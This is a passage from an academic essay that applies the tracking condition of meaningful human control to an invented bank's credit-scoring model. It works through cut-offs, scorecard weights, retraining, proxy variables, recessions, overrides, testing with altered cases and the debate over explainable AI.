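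This risks making the tracking condition too easy to meet. Any system would pass if the people who deployed it knew what it did and would have chosen a different one if they had objected. Even a bank that decided every application by coin toss would pass if its directors wanted a lottery. Tracking would then add very little to the tracing condition, which already requires someone to understand the system.

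The threat is smaller once one specifies which reasons the model tracks. It tracks the directors' wish for cheap screening but not a wish to lend to everyone who can repay, because it refuses applicants with new jobs whether or not they are reliable. So the bank can honestly defend a refusal only by saying that finding out whether the applicant was a bad risk would have cost too much.

The directors also have to know about the things they would object to. They may know that the model is crude but not that it refuses nearly everyone who has recently changed jobs to care for a relative. If they would have rejected the model because of this, it fails to track their reasons on this point, even though they knew it was crude when they bought it.

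The commander's attack may be over in minutes, while the bank will use its model for years. If the directors change their minds in the third year and a contract prevents them from replacing the model, the refusals will continue. The directors had control when they bought the model because they knew what they were buying, but they will have lost it by then.

So the condition is not empty, but the system tracks the directors' reasons only weakly. Directors whose reasons affect only the purchase contribute little more than the very general plan that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio found insufficient for control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's verdict on the commander would be more convincing if they had distinguished control over whether to use a system from control over its particular decisions.

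### Control without goodness

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that meaningful human control doesn't in itself protect against evil controllers. For example, a bank's directors might want to exclude an ethnic minority, and have their staff adjust the model until it does so and readjust it whenever the directors decide to exclude someone else. This bank would track its directors' reasons far better than the bank with the crude model, but it would treat people much worse. The directors would have no excuse, since they couldn't claim that the model did something they didn't want, but that wouldn't reduce the harm to the applicants.

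Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven nevertheless regard meaningful control, and therefore tracking, as necessary for a system to be morally good. Judged only by its decisions, though, a bank's system can be good without tracking the directors' reasons. A third bank might buy a model from a supplier who happens to care about fairness, and its applicants would get fair decisions whatever the directors thought. But the directors would have no influence over whether the decisions stayed fair. If the supplier's next version were unfair, even directors who wanted to treat people fairly would go on refusing the wrong applicants.

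## Changes in the overseer's assumptions, worked through in credit scoring

When a head of credit changes her mind, the lender's staff can leave the model alone if it will respond anyway, change a setting such as the cut-off, retrain the model on newer records, or let a person override individual decisions. Each option works for only some changes, and some take more than a year.

Kozlovski lists fields where people have applied the theory of meaningful human control, including surgical robots, medical diagnosis, smart homes, automated vehicles and military drones. The list doesn't name credit, though it ends with "and more". *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) comes close to applying the theory to credit. It uses round tables, expert interviews and a model of the lending process to study what influences the people who work with automated credit systems, and it cites Santoni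 de Sio and van den Hoven's view that good decisions follow human moral reasons. Nobody seems to have published an example that works through a change in an overseer's reasons in credit scoring, though one may well exist. The example here therefore uses an invented bank, applicants and amounts.

### Deriving the cut-off

Suppose a bank offers loans of £5,000. On average it gains G = £500 when a borrower repays and loses L = £4,500 when a borrower defaults. If p is an applicant's probability of default, the bank's expected gain from lending is

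(1 − p)G − pL

This is positive if pL is less than (1 − p)G, which is the same as

p < G / (G + L)

With these amounts the cut-off is 500/5,000, or 10%.

The applicant is a warehouse supervisor who started his job three months ago and moved house for it. His credit file shows two missed payments. The model estimates his probability of default at 12%, so the bank refuses him because it would expect to lose £100 on the loan (0.88 × £500 − 0.12 × £4,500 = −£100).

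The formula can also be used to calculate, from a lender's cut-off, how bad the lender considers a default relative to the benefit of a repaid loan. If the cut-off is a 10% probability of default, the lender treats a default as nine times as bad as a repaid loan is good. *Unpacking the Black Box* (2021), which studies how regulators could constrain credit models, assumes for some of its results that a lender approves everyone with a repayment probability of at least 85%. That would be the right rule for a lender that loses about 5.7 times as much on a default as it gains on a repaid loan.

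When the head of credit uses this formula, she assumes that the estimates are correct as probabilities, not just that they rank applicants in the right order. She also assumes that G and L are about the same for everyone, that the bank has enough money to lend to everyone who qualifies, and that refusing any applicant costs nothing.

### Caring more about wrongful refusals

Suppose the head of credit reads a batch of complaints and concludes that refusing someone who would have repaid is a harm the bank should count. She decides that avoiding this harm is worth £250, so G becomes £750. The new cut-off is 750/5,250, or 14.3%, and the bank approves the supervisor.

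The bank still expects to lose £100 on his loan. There is an 88% chance that refusing him would have been a mistake, so she values avoiding that risk at 0.88 × £250 = £220, which outweighs the loss. G is no longer simply a profit. Züger and colleagues say that banks call a credit decision good if it is at least profitable, carries a low risk of default and complies with the law, but that further ethical standards may matter. Since this change costs the bank money, the head of credit may need the risk committee's approval.

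The overseer only has to change a setting. The model's estimate rightly stays at 12%, because she hasn't learned anything new about the supervisor's chances of repaying. Retraining the model would not help, because repayment records don't show how bad it is to refuse someone. A loan officer could get the same result by approving everyone between 10% and 14.3% by hand, but that would take more work than changing one number.

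The new cut-off doesn't show why she changed it. If the bank had found a way to recover more from defaulters, so that L fell to £3,000 while G stayed at £500, the cut-off would also be 14.3%. Suppose recoveries later fall to their old level. The bank should then move the cut-off back if it had changed it because of recoveries, but not if it had changed it because of wrongful refusals. Staff who know only the cut-off can't tell whether to move it back.

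### Giving up the job-tenure assumption

With the cut-off back at 10%, the head of credit might instead stop believing that short job tenure is a sign of risk. The bank's model is a scorecard that adds up a contribution from each answer on the form to get the log-odds of default, ln(p / (1 − p)). For the supervisor, whose probability of default is 12%, this is ln(0.12/0.88), or about −1.99. His short tenure adds 0.8 to the sum. Without it, the sum is −2.79, which corresponds to a probability of about 5.8%, so the bank would approve him.

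Staff can again do this in a scorecard by changing one setting, the tenure contribution, to zero. Many newer models have no such number to change. A model that combines hundreds of decision trees, for example, may use job tenure in many of them, each time together with other answers, so staff would have to retrain it.

The obvious way to retrain is to delete job tenure from the data and fit the model to the old repayment records. This can bring the assumption back. Suppose that three quarters of the applicants who match the supervisor's other answers, including his recent move, have also just changed jobs. In the old records these people defaulted at 12%, and the quarter with long tenure defaulted at 5.8%. A well-fitted model that can't see tenure will give them all the average:

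0.75 × 12% + 0.25 × 5.8% ≈ 10.4%

The head of credit wanted to stop penalising people for changing jobs, but the bank still refuses the supervisor, this time because he moved house. Because of her attempt, it now also refuses someone with the same answers who has been in his job for ten years and whose estimate used to be 5.8%.

*Artificial Intelligence and Financial Services* (2025), a handbook chapter, gives a similar example of someone who moves often because a well-paid job requires it. The model counts the moves against this applicant if most successful past borrowers stayed put, because it finds correlations without identifying their causes. Adding inputs creates more ways for the remaining ones to stand in for a deleted one. The chapter says the German company Kreditech found the font on an applicant's devices to be an important variable in its system. It would be hard to guess in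 advance which deleted assumptions a font could stand in for.

A better method, at least for a scorecard, is for staff to keep job tenure in the data while they fit the model, so that the other answers don't absorb its effect, and then score every applicant as if their tenure were the same. If they score everyone as having long tenure, the supervisor gets 5.8% again. If 30% of all applicants have short tenure, staff could instead add the average contribution, 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, to everyone's log-odds. This gives the supervisor about 7.2% and keeps the model from underestimating risk overall.

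Staff can also build an assumption into the model's training. For example, higher income should not normally raise the risk of default, but an unconstrained model built with XGBoost, a common method for combining decision trees, may find patterns in the data where it does. IE University's *Rethinking AI in Credit Decision-Making* compares such a model with one constrained to prevent this, using data from LendingClub, an American lending platform. The constraint lets an overseer's view of income affect the result even where the records point the other way. But constraining job tenure alone would not stop a model from using a recent move as a proxy for it.

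Her reason for giving up the assumption also matters. If she thinks that short tenure doesn't predict default, she is making a claim about borrowers and could be wrong. If people like the supervisor do default at 12%, the bank will lose an average of £100 on each of them, and whether the model ought to follow her anyway depends on whether tracking concerns motivating or normative reasons. Alternatively, she might accept that tenure predicts default but think it unfair to hold it against people. In that case, 5.8% isn't her estimate of their default risk, and it would be more honest to leave the estimate at 12% and give applicants with short tenure a higher cut-off.

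### Arrears that were a bank's mistake

The supervisor comes to a branch with a letter in which his former bank admits that its software failed to send the two payments he appears to have missed. The head of credit usually assumes that missed payments reveal something about the borrower, but these don't. They add 1.0 to his log-odds of default. Without them, his probability of default would be about 4.8%, below the 10% cut-off.

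The scorecard has a field for missed payments but none for the reasons behind them, so it returns 12% regardless of what the head of credit thinks of the letter. Trystan Goetze gives a similar example in *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the American Philosophical Association's blog. A student who applies for a loan in person can mention being a student and get a favourable offer despite having no credit history, but an online form might not include a question about student status.

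If the credit bureau deletes the two missed payments, the existing model and cut-off will give the right answer the next time he applies. Until then, someone has to override the score. Züger and colleagues propose "special case handling" as a distinct role for people in automated lending. HIIG, the Berlin research institute where most of them work, considers human judgement essential in ambiguous cases.

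An override is quick, but it helps only people whose cases reach an officer. Suppose the software failure affected 3,000 customers. This year 40 of them apply for a loan, and ten of those bring a letter. The head of credit's reason applies to all 40, so a bank that relies on overrides follows her reason in a quarter of the cases. To reach the other 30, it would have to get a list of the affected customers from the bank that made the mistake and correct their data in bulk.

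The officer also has to be willing to disagree with the score. *Trust, Automation Bias and Aversion* (Gsenger and Strle, 2021) reports that child welfare workers in Pennsylvania tended to move their own risk estimates towards the model's, even though they could have used their discretion. The paper also cites research suggesting that people defer less to systems that help them analyse information than to systems that recommend an action. It would therefore be better for the officer to see "two missed payments, cause disputed" before she sees "refuse".

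*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that a system fails the tracking condition if it runs by itself and allows people to intervene only in extreme cases. A bank where an officer can read the letter only after a formal complaint would be close to this.

### A recession

In the last example, the head of credit learned something about one person. A recession changes the risk of nearly everyone, so her assumption that next year's borrowers will behave like those in the records is now false. She knows this from the news before the effects appear in the bank's data.

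Suppose the recession raises everyone's odds of default by half. This adds ln(1.5), or about 0.41, to each applicant's log-odds. If the model puts an applicant's probability of default at 8%, her actual probability is 11.5%, and the bank will approve her although it should expect to lose about £77 on her loan. The fixed model's scores change only if applicants' answers do, for example if they report lower incomes. The scores don't account for the added risk that someone with the same job and salary as last year will lose that job in the spring.

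If the effect is uniform, the bank can account for this change by lowering the cut-off on the old estimates from 10% to 6.9%, because an old estimate of 6.9% corresponds to a new one of 10%. Real recessions are less uniform. If hotel workers' odds of default triple while nurses' odds stay the same, a single cut-off will refuse too many nurses and approve too many hotel workers.

Retraining can pick up such differences, but only after people have had time to default. If the recession starts in January and the model predicts default within 12 months, the bank won't have full results for loans made between January and March until the end of the following March. If building and checking the new model takes another three months, it will be ready 18 months after the recession began. By then the recession may be over, and a model fitted to recession loans would be too pessimistic.

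Mixing the recession loans with older ones avoids this but weakens the response. Suppose staff train the model on three years of loans, of which only the last three months fall in the recession. The group that now defaults at 11.5% will get an estimate of

(33 × 8% + 3 × 11.5%) / 36 ≈ 8.3%

if the bank made the same number of loans each month. The new model would hardly differ from the old one.

Borrowers with existing loans start to miss payments within weeks, so the head of credit can move the cut-off on that evidence before the model is retrained, and correct it later. Statisticians use the term "concept drift" for a change in the relation between the inputs and the outcome. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) proposes methods that update the explanations of credit scores as borrowers' behaviour and economic conditions change, so that risk officers can see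 how these changes affect the scores. This could help her notice sooner that a model is out of date, but she or her staff would still have to act on it.

### What retraining follows

Retraining suits a recession better than it suits the job-tenure case because of what training does. For a typical scorecard, the computer searches for the weights that minimise

−Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

where the sum runs over past borrowers, p is the model's estimate for each one, and y is 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 otherwise. The head of credit's opinions don't appear in this expression. If she had reached the opposite conclusion about job tenure, the same records would have produced the same weights.

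A bank that retrains its model every month can therefore look responsive without following its overseer at all. Frequent retraining may even undo her decisions. If staff set the tenure contribution to zero by hand in March but leave job tenure in the data, the next scheduled retraining will restore the 0.8 in April.

Old records can also reflect conditions that no longer exist. In the handbook chapter's example, unmarried women in some countries used to face legal or cultural obstacles that made them more likely to default. A model trained on data from that time lowers an unmarried woman's score today, even where the obstacles are gone. The head of credit may know this, but the change will not show up in the model's data until enough unmarried women have borrowed and repaid under the new conditions.

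People can make retraining follow the overseer's views by removing records from before a certain date, redefining what counts as a default, adding an input or imposing a constraint. In each case, somebody has to know what she now thinks and change the data or the training method to match.

Missing records are a further problem. Suppose 1,000 people with short job tenure applied last year and the bank refused 700 of them. It has repayment records only for the 300 it accepted, who must have had something else in their favour. If the other 700 would have repaid just as reliably, the bank will have no record of it. The bank learns whom it wrongly approved when they default, but it doesn't learn whom it wrongly refused.

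Some of the 700 will have borrowed elsewhere, and the credit bureau may have records of whether they repaid. Lenders also use methods called reject inference to estimate how refused applicants would have behaved. The simplest methods assume that refused applicants would have repaid as often as accepted ones with similar answers, but the bank is trying to find out whether that is true.

A more direct test would be to lend to 200 randomly chosen applicants with short tenure whose default risk the model puts at 12%. If the model is right, about 24 will default and the trial will cost the bank about £20,000. If the head of credit is right and their real risk is 5.8%, about 12 will default and the bank will gain about £42,000. Chance alone would seldom explain the difference between 24 and 12 defaults. But the bank would have to wait a year for the result, and each default would also harm the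 borrower.

The earlier change to the cut-off produces some of this evidence as a side effect. When the head of credit raises the cut-off to 14.3% because she cares more about wrongful refusals, the bank begins to lend to people whose estimated risk of default is between 10% and 14.3%. A year later, it will have repayment records for this group, which it lacked before.

### How long the bank takes to follow

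The table shows how the four changes compare. The times are rough and belong to this invented bank.

| What the head of credit now thinks | Fixed model | Changed setting | Retraining | Human override | Time until decisions follow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrongful refusals matter more | No effect | Works: the cut-off rises to 14.3% | No effect | Works, but one applicant at a time | Up to a month, mostly waiting for the risk committee |
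| Short job tenure is no sign of risk | No effect | Works in a scorecard | Works only if staff prevent other inputs from standing in for tenure | Helps people who reach an officer | A day in a scorecard, 11 months if it has to wait for the next rebuild |
| These arrears were a bank's mistake | Works once somebody corrects the record | No effect | No effect without a new input | Works | An hour by override, several weeks through the credit bureau |
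| A recession has raised the risk of default | Responds only to changed answers | Works roughly: the cut-off falls to 6.9% | Works, but late | Too slow for everyone at once | A few days for the cut-off, 18 months for retraining |

The two conditionals that define tracking don't mention time. One could add a time limit by requiring that if a reason stopped holding at time t, the system would stop acting on it by time t + d. Somebody would then have to decide how large d may be, just as they have to decide how many errors to tolerate.

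The damage from a delay depends on how many decisions it affects as well as how long it lasts. If n people apply each month and the change should affect a share s of them, a delay of d months leads to n × s × d decisions that the head of credit would now reject. With 1,000 applicants a month, if 6% fall between 10% and 14.3%, a month's wait for the committee leads to 60 such refusals. If 5% are refused only because of their job tenure, an 11-month wait for a rebuild leads to 550. A bank with ten applicants a month could wait much longer before doing as much damage.

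Baum and colleagues include speed in a requirement they call modifiability. When an overseer revises her instructions, the revision has to reach the system reliably, one consideration at a time, and about as fast as she reviews the results. A process that needs full retraining for every revision fails this requirement. They also point out that if a revision takes too long, the next review will examine behaviour from before it took effect. At the bank, a head of credit who reviews refusals every quarter but waits five months for each change would keep finding the problem she thought she had fixed, and might well correct it a second time.

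Even if the model takes a long time to change, the bank can change its decisions sooner. While the head of credit waits for the rebuild, the bank can send the 50 applicants affected each month to an officer, or give applicants with short tenure a higher cut-off. Both are imprecise substitutes, but they are better than 550 refusals that nobody at the bank would defend.

Much of this depends on choices the bank made when it bought the model. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take the pilot's duty to check his cockpit in advance and extend it to users in general. So before signing a contract, the head of credit should ask the supplier how long it takes to remove an input, who may do it, and what happens to the removed input at the next retraining.

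### Changes the bank should not follow

Suppose the head of credit has her car stolen in Eastfield, a poor district of the city, and decides that people from Eastfield can't be trusted. She has staff add 0.8 to the log-odds of everyone who lives there. The bank now refuses any Eastfield resident whose estimate would otherwise have been above about 4.8%. An Eastfield applicant at 6%, whom it would have approved a day earlier, now gets 12.4% and is refused.

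This change is as easy to make as the change to the cut-off and takes effect as fast. But the tracking condition concerns only the relevant reasons, so following whatever the overseer currently believes is not enough to meet it. Kozlovski thinks a car should follow its passenger's instructions about the destination but ignore his goal of causing a traffic jam by driving slowly in the left lane. Similarly, the bank can follow the head of credit's judgement about the cost of a default and ignore her opinion of Eastfield.

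Recognising such changes is harder. Suppose Eastfield's largest factory is about to close. This affects whether some residents will repay, and a careless analyst might respond by adding the same 0.8 for the whole district. The setting would look identical in both cases, so one has to ask for the reason to tell them apart. Knowing the reason also points to a better response to the closure, which is to ask applicants where they work, because the closure makes a factory worker from another district more likely to lose their job but not a nurse who lives in Eastfield.

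Repayment records will not correct the prejudice quickly, if at all. The bank now refuses most Eastfield applicants, so it collects few records that could show they would have repaid. If other lenders shared the head of credit's opinion, the credit bureau wouldn't have many either.

The handbook chapter lists ZIP codes among the inputs that can predict default, so retraining may also produce a penalty for Eastfield without any prejudice from the head of credit. But a postal code can stand in for race. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) says that EU law restricts fully automated decisions based on data about race, but that it is unclear how far this extends to decisions based on a proxy such as a postal code. If the head of credit objected to such a penalty, the bank should follow her rather than the records. So neither the records nor the overseer should be trusted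 as a general rule.

Following less sinister changes can also be a mistake. A head of credit who has just watched a florist default on a large loan may want to refuse all florists, but might feel differently after looking at the figures for the other 200. People often reconsider conclusions they reach when angry or frightened, so a system that acted on every conclusion within a minute would act on many that they soon regret.

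Some delay is therefore useful. The bank could require a written reason and a second signature for any change to the model, but this would also slow down good changes, such as the one about job tenure. As a compromise, the bank could let the head of credit relax a rule at once but require a second person to approve any new ground for refusal. This would need exceptions, such as during a recession, when relaxing the rules is the more dangerous change.

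If reasons come with roles, a further test is whether a person's role gives her the authority to act on a particular reason. The head of credit's job gives her the authority to decide how much risk the bank takes, but not to punish a district for a theft.

### Reasons with exceptions

The arrears case is an example of defeasible reasoning, in which a new fact can make someone withdraw a conclusion. The head of credit infers from two missed payments that the supervisor is a bad risk. When she learns that his bank failed to send them, she withdraws this conclusion, though she still knows that the payments didn't arrive. In deductive logic, by contrast, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when one adds more. Logicians therefore call deduction monotonic and defeasible reasoning non-monotonic.

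Baum and colleagues think that an overseer's reasons generally have this structure. In their example, a researcher may normally decline unsolicited requests from journalists, but not when the journalist is a long-standing collaborator. They argue that no fuller statement of the original rule could have covered this exception in advance. They mention John Horty's formal theory, in which reasons are defaults that hold unless something defeats them, and an ordering determines which reasons defeat which.

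A scorecard handles only some of this. A good salary can outweigh missed payments, because the scorecard adds the two contributions together. The letter from the bank does something different: it shows that the missed payments shouldn't have counted in the first place. To represent this, the scorecard would need a contribution such as

1.0 × (missed payments) × (1 − bank's mistake)

where the second bracket becomes zero if the payments were the bank's mistake. This is easy to write down, but it requires a field for the bank's mistake. And there are many other possible exceptions, such as identity theft, a hospital stay or a postal strike. The bank can add fields for the common ones and will never have a field for all of them.

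A new fact can turn a reason for a decision into a reason against it. Baum and colleagues draw on Jonathan Dancy's view that a feature which counts in favour of something in one case can count against it in another. Short job tenure might count against an applicant who was dismissed from his last job and in favour of one who left it for a promotion, but a fixed contribution of 0.8 has the same sign for both.

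Exceptions to a rule call for a different response than rules the overseer has abandoned. After reading the letter, the head of credit still thinks that missed payments usually matter, so the scorecard should keep counting them while an officer handles the supervisor's case. When she decides that job tenure doesn't matter for anyone, overriding individual decisions is a poor solution, because the scorecard will be wrong in every case where tenure decides the outcome.

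### A written agenda that people can revise

Since nobody can list all the exceptions in advance, Baum and colleagues suggest that the overseer write down what she can and revise it as cases come up. They call the result a normative agenda, an explicit and documented statement of the conditions under which she delegates decisions to a system. They developed the idea for AI agents that carry out long series of tasks, but its four kinds of content fit the bank quite well:

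- purposes, such as lending to people who can repay, with £250 as the value of avoiding a wrongful refusal;
- limits on authority, such as a ban on using an applicant's district;
- considerations, such as that missed payments count unless someone else caused them, and that job tenure doesn't count;
- triggers for involving a person, such as a disputed credit file or a sudden rise in missed payments.

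The overseer specifies the agenda, the system runs, and she inspects the results and revises the agenda. By inspecting the results, she can discover commitments she had never put into words, such as an objection to refusing credit to nearly everyone who changed jobs to care for a relative.

Baum and colleagues require the agenda to preserve the structure of the reasons. They say a closed list of rules, or a target that hides the considerations behind it, fails to do this even if every individual decision is correct. By that standard, a scorecard and a cut-off can't serve as the agenda. No one can tell from a cut-off of 14.3% whether the head of credit cares more about wrongful refusals or expects to recover more from defaulters. The agenda would record which it was and why she removed job tenure, which would help whoever notices in April that the weight has come back.

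But a separate document can easily diverge from the model. The agenda might say that job tenure doesn't count while the scorecard still adds 0.8 for it. Baum and colleagues regard an agenda that no available mechanism can put into effect as only "articulated intent". They think people should postpone using a high-risk system until it meets their requirements. The bank could keep automated lending for other applicants and have officers decide applications from people with short job tenure until the supplier delivers a scorecard without the penalty.

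## How to test whether a system tracks its overseer's reasons

A written agenda records what the head of credit wants from the bank's lending process, but it is no evidence that the process follows her reasons. The 2018 definition requires such evidence, since it says responsiveness must be demonstrable and verifiable. A good track record isn't enough, because the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow also had one. Someone has to examine cases where following her reasons would lead to a different decision from ignoring them. If past applications include too few of these cases, the bank has to create hypothetical ones.

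### Altered cases

As with the thermometer, one can find out what a system tracks by changing one factor and holding the others constant. For loan applications, this takes four steps:

1. Name one of the overseer's reasons and the answers on the form that bear on it.
2. Copy a real application and change only those answers.
3. Ask the overseer which decision her reasons call for on each version, and write down her reply.
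4. Put both versions through the process and compare the decisions with her reply.

Researchers test employers for discrimination in much the same way, by sending out pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name. They check whether the applicants are treated equally, whereas the bank checks whether its results match its overseer's reasons. The overseer has to reply before she sees the results, because she may have formed her opinions by watching the model. The bank's test applications should also pass through every stage, including review by any officer who can override the score.

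Suppose the head of credit has given up the job-tenure assumption, but nobody has changed the scorecard. The tester starts with the warehouse supervisor's application and assumes this time that the two missed payments were his own fault. The cut-off is 10%.

| Version of the application | Scorecard's estimate | Bank's decision | Decision her reasons call for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New job, two missed payments (the original) | 12% | Refuse | Approve |
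| Ten years in the job, two missed payments | 5.8% | Approve | Approve |
| New job, no missed payments | 4.8% | Approve | Approve |
| Ten years in the job, no missed payments | 2.2% | Approve | Approve |

The fault shows in the upper two rows, where the decision depends on job tenure and she thinks it shouldn't. It doesn't show in the lower two because, without the missed payments, the supervisor's estimated risk is so low that the penalty for a new job can't take him above the cut-off. So the tester should choose applications near the cut-off, or compare the risk estimates as well as the decisions. The test also needs cases where her reasons support a refusal, since a bank that lent to everybody would agree with her in all four rows.

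The number of test cases needed depends on how reliable the system has to be. If it ignored a decisive reason one time in twenty, the chance that it would get all 59 of 59 independent cases right would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. Passing all 59 is therefore fairly good evidence that the failure rate is below one in twenty. This holds only if the tester draws the cases at random from the situations that the claim covers, since 59 versions of the supervisor's application would show very little about cases involving florists.

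All of this changes the facts about applicants but not the head of credit's reasons. The bank could hold a rehearsal to test whether it would follow a change in her reasons. She picks a plausible change of mind, such as no longer counting missed payments more than three years old, and gives the instruction through the usual channels. Her staff and the supplier carry it out on a copy of the system. The tester then runs a stored set of applications through the copy, checks that the right decisions have changed, and notes how long the change took. A rehearsal could reveal an 11-month wait for a rebuild before any applicant suffers from it. People may work faster when they know they are being timed, so the measured time is probably a little shorter than it would be in practice.

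### What altered cases miss

A tester can vary only the factors that someone has identified. If nobody at the bank has considered people who leave a job to care for a relative, no test will include them. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues recommend finding the relevant reasons through interviews, workshops and reviews of earlier cases. This should uncover more reasons to test, but it can't make the list complete.

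The bank can also look for reasons that aren't on the list. For example, the head of credit could decide 200 randomly chosen applications without seeing their scores and then explain each disagreement with the bank's decision. Some of her explanations will give reasons she hadn't recognized before. Others will turn out to be mistakes, because she might decide the same application differently on different days. Including a few applications twice without telling her would help detect this inconsistency.

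Some altered cases are unrealistic. If the tester changes "three months in the job" to "ten years" on a 24-year-old's form, the applicant would have started the job at 14. The records probably contain nobody like him, so the model's estimate is little more than a guess and the test result means little. Some unfamiliar combinations are still worth testing, because tracking requires the right response in situations that could arise, and a recession will produce applicants unlike anyone in last year's records.

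Correlated inputs cause more trouble. When staff deleted job tenure, the retrained model penalised the supervisor's house move instead. If the tester now changes the supervisor's tenure, the decision stays the same because the model no longer has that input. The bank passes the test, although it still in effect refuses him for his new job.

Changing his house move as well would get him approved, but this doesn't settle what the bank is penalising, because the head of credit might think that moving house is itself a sign of risk. Putting one application through both the old and the new model is more informative. When staff deleted tenure, someone with ten years in the job and the supervisor's other answers went from 5.8% to 10.4%. That is a rise of 0.64 in the log-odds, so the penalty for moving house now includes most of the 0.8 that the old model added for a new job. The comparison works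 because somebody suspected the house move. In a model with hundreds of inputs, the penalty could spread over a combination that nobody would think to check.

### The dispute over explanation

A tester can run altered cases through a model without understanding it, but some philosophers think the people in charge need more than such tests. Joshua Brand, a researcher at Télécom Paris, argues that explanations of a system's outputs allow people to justify what they do in morally important situations, which helps make them responsible for their decisions. In his view, this responsibility brings meaningful human control, and he concludes that such control requires explainable AI.

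Schmidt, Baum and colleagues make a similar argument in *From responsibility to reason-giving explainable artificial intelligence* (2022). They think closing a responsibility gap often requires a human who is directly responsible for the particular decision. But people are responsible only if they know enough about what they are doing, and someone who bases a decision on a recommendation doesn't know enough unless she has access to an explanation of it. They consider explanations in terms of reasons especially suitable, and support this with a case in which the human and the system disagree.

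A disagreement at the bank shows why this is plausible. A loan officer thinks the supervisor is a good risk, but her screen shows "refuse". The model may be using relevant information she overlooked, or it may be penalizing him for having a new job. Unless she knows the grounds for the recommendation, she can't tell whether to follow it. If she knows them and still refuses him, she has taken a position she can defend or be blamed for. Schmidt makes this point in *That wasn't me!* about recruiters who reject an applicant on a program's recommendation.

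Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, thinks that the demand for explainable AI is misdirected, because the need for an explanation depends on the action rather than on who or what performs it. He expects his daughter to explain herself when she hits her brother, because hitting hurts someone, but he doesn't mind if she suddenly starts to dance and can't say why. It would be absurd to require children to be able to explain everything they do. Likewise, a loan refusal calls for an explanation whether a person or a computer makes it, but a move in the board game Go doesn't.

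He concludes that people should use opaque learned models only for work that needs no explanation. One of his examples is software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. He reports that it is 93% accurate, against 73% for human operators, and 30 seconds faster on average. He argues that if it misses a case, the caller is no worse off than without it, though he mentions the worry that operators might stop listening for the signs themselves. He also accepts a program that flags suspicious credit card payments, because the customer can simply confirm the purchase. Refusing a loan is his standard example of a decision that such a model should not make.

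Robbins also presents supporters of explainable AI with a dilemma. Suppose a bank's model rejects an applicant because he is short and lives in a mainly dark-skinned neighbourhood. An officer can use this explanation to overrule the model only if she already knows that these are bad grounds. But if the bank knows which considerations are acceptable, it can write them into ordinary rules and doesn't need machine learning.

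This doesn't quite follow, because the head of credit may know that debts and income are acceptable considerations without knowing how much each should count. A scorecard uses her list of considerations, with weights fitted to the repayment records, and her staff can still see why it refused someone. The dilemma is more convincing for a model that uses hundreds of inputs, since nobody has decided in advance whether, for instance, the fonts on an applicant's phone are acceptable grounds.

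Robbins (2025) goes further in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, arguing that explanations from methods such as LIME and SHAP have no ethical value. These methods estimate how much each input contributed to one output of an opaque model. But a learned pattern may have no equivalent in human language, so nobody could check whether an explanation translates it correctly. He cites an experiment in which people with advanced knowledge of mathematics and machine learning classified cases no better with SHAP explanations than without them. When people can check an output directly, as a biopsy checks whether a mole is cancerous, the explanation adds nothing to their control. They can't check a loan refusal that way, but an explanation of the refusal could miss a combination of inputs that stands in for race.

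The comparison with translation seems too pessimistic, because the bank can check an explanation with an altered case. If SHAP attributes the supervisor's refusal mainly to his new job, the tester can give him ten years in the job and see whether the estimate falls. If it doesn't, the explanation is wrong or at least misleading. Even when it does, the explanation has only helped the tester find something worth testing. Robbins accepts that explanations could suggest hypotheses to medical researchers in this way, and he is right that none of this would rule out a hidden proxy for race.

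Both sides agree that a person who is accountable for a loan refusal should know the reasons for it. They disagree about whether an opaque model with an added explanation can supply those reasons, and Robbins prefers rules that people can read.

If Brand and Schmidt et al. are right, the head of credit needs to know the grounds for the system's decisions as well as the decisions themselves. Knowing the grounds would help her test for tracking, because the right decision can rest on the wrong ground. Robbins gives the example of a chess player who picks the best move because it makes the board look balanced. Nobody should take that player's advice next time. But an explanation describes the model as it is today. She couldn't learn from it whether the bank would remove the penalty for a new job if she asked, so the bank would still need the rehearsal.

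If Robbins is right, the bank should refuse people only under rules it can inspect, which would also make tracking easier to demonstrate. Staff could look up the weight on job tenure instead of inferring it from dozens of altered cases. Readable rules can still be out of date. The tracking condition also applies where nobody is owed an explanation. If the bank decides that locking customers' cards abroad does more harm than it had assumed, its fraud program should raise fewer alarms. The bank can test for this change without explaining any single alarm. So an opaque model can track its overseer's reasons, but the people testing it will have less idea which reasons to test.

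*Meaningful human control over opaque machines* (Robbins 2020) proposes that machines should only describe, leaving evaluation to people. A program may report that a man is alone and loitering, but a human should decide whether he is suspicious. At a bank, a 12% probability of default looks like a description, and "too risky" is an evaluation that the head of credit made for all applicants when she set the cut-off. On this reading, the bank may already be following the proposal. But Robbins also wants people to be able to verify the descriptions if necessary, and no one can verify a 12% risk for one applicant. The bank can only check whether about 12 in every 100 such borrowers default.

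### Four design properties

Tests can find a failure in a finished system. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues ask what designers should build in beforehand. They are engineers, computer scientists, philosophers and designers, and they worked out four properties by asking together what would make tracking and tracing possible:

1. The system has an explicit moral operational design domain, a boundary around what it ought to do as well as what it can do, and stays within it.
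2. The humans and the software have compatible representations of the task, the situation and each other.
3. The relevant humans have the ability and authority to control the system.
4. Explicit links connect the system's actions to humans who are aware of their moral responsibility.

The boundary helps with tracking by keeping the system in situations where people want it to act. It also helps with tracing, because writing it down makes people aware of what they are responsible for. Physical limits are fairly easy to enforce. For example, geofencing can keep a drone out of an area, and some aircraft block commands that would take them outside safe flight. Moral limits are harder to enforce, partly because people disagree about them. In the hiring example, the employer wants more applicants and less discrimination, while the applicants may care about how they present themselves. Cavalcante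 Siebert and colleagues therefore expect the boundary to remain blurred and want people to decide when to depart from it.

Compatible representations matter most for tracking. If the hiring program represents "creativity" differently from the employer, it can rank candidates consistently and still miss what the employer is looking for. The representations should include people's reasons, and both sides should update them when the reasons change. One technique is to infer a person's goals from her behaviour, but Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because people don't always act in line with their goals. A scorecard's only representation is its fields and weights, which staff have to update.

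The requirement of ability and authority draws on work by Frank Flemisch and colleagues, who hold that these should be in proportion to responsibility:

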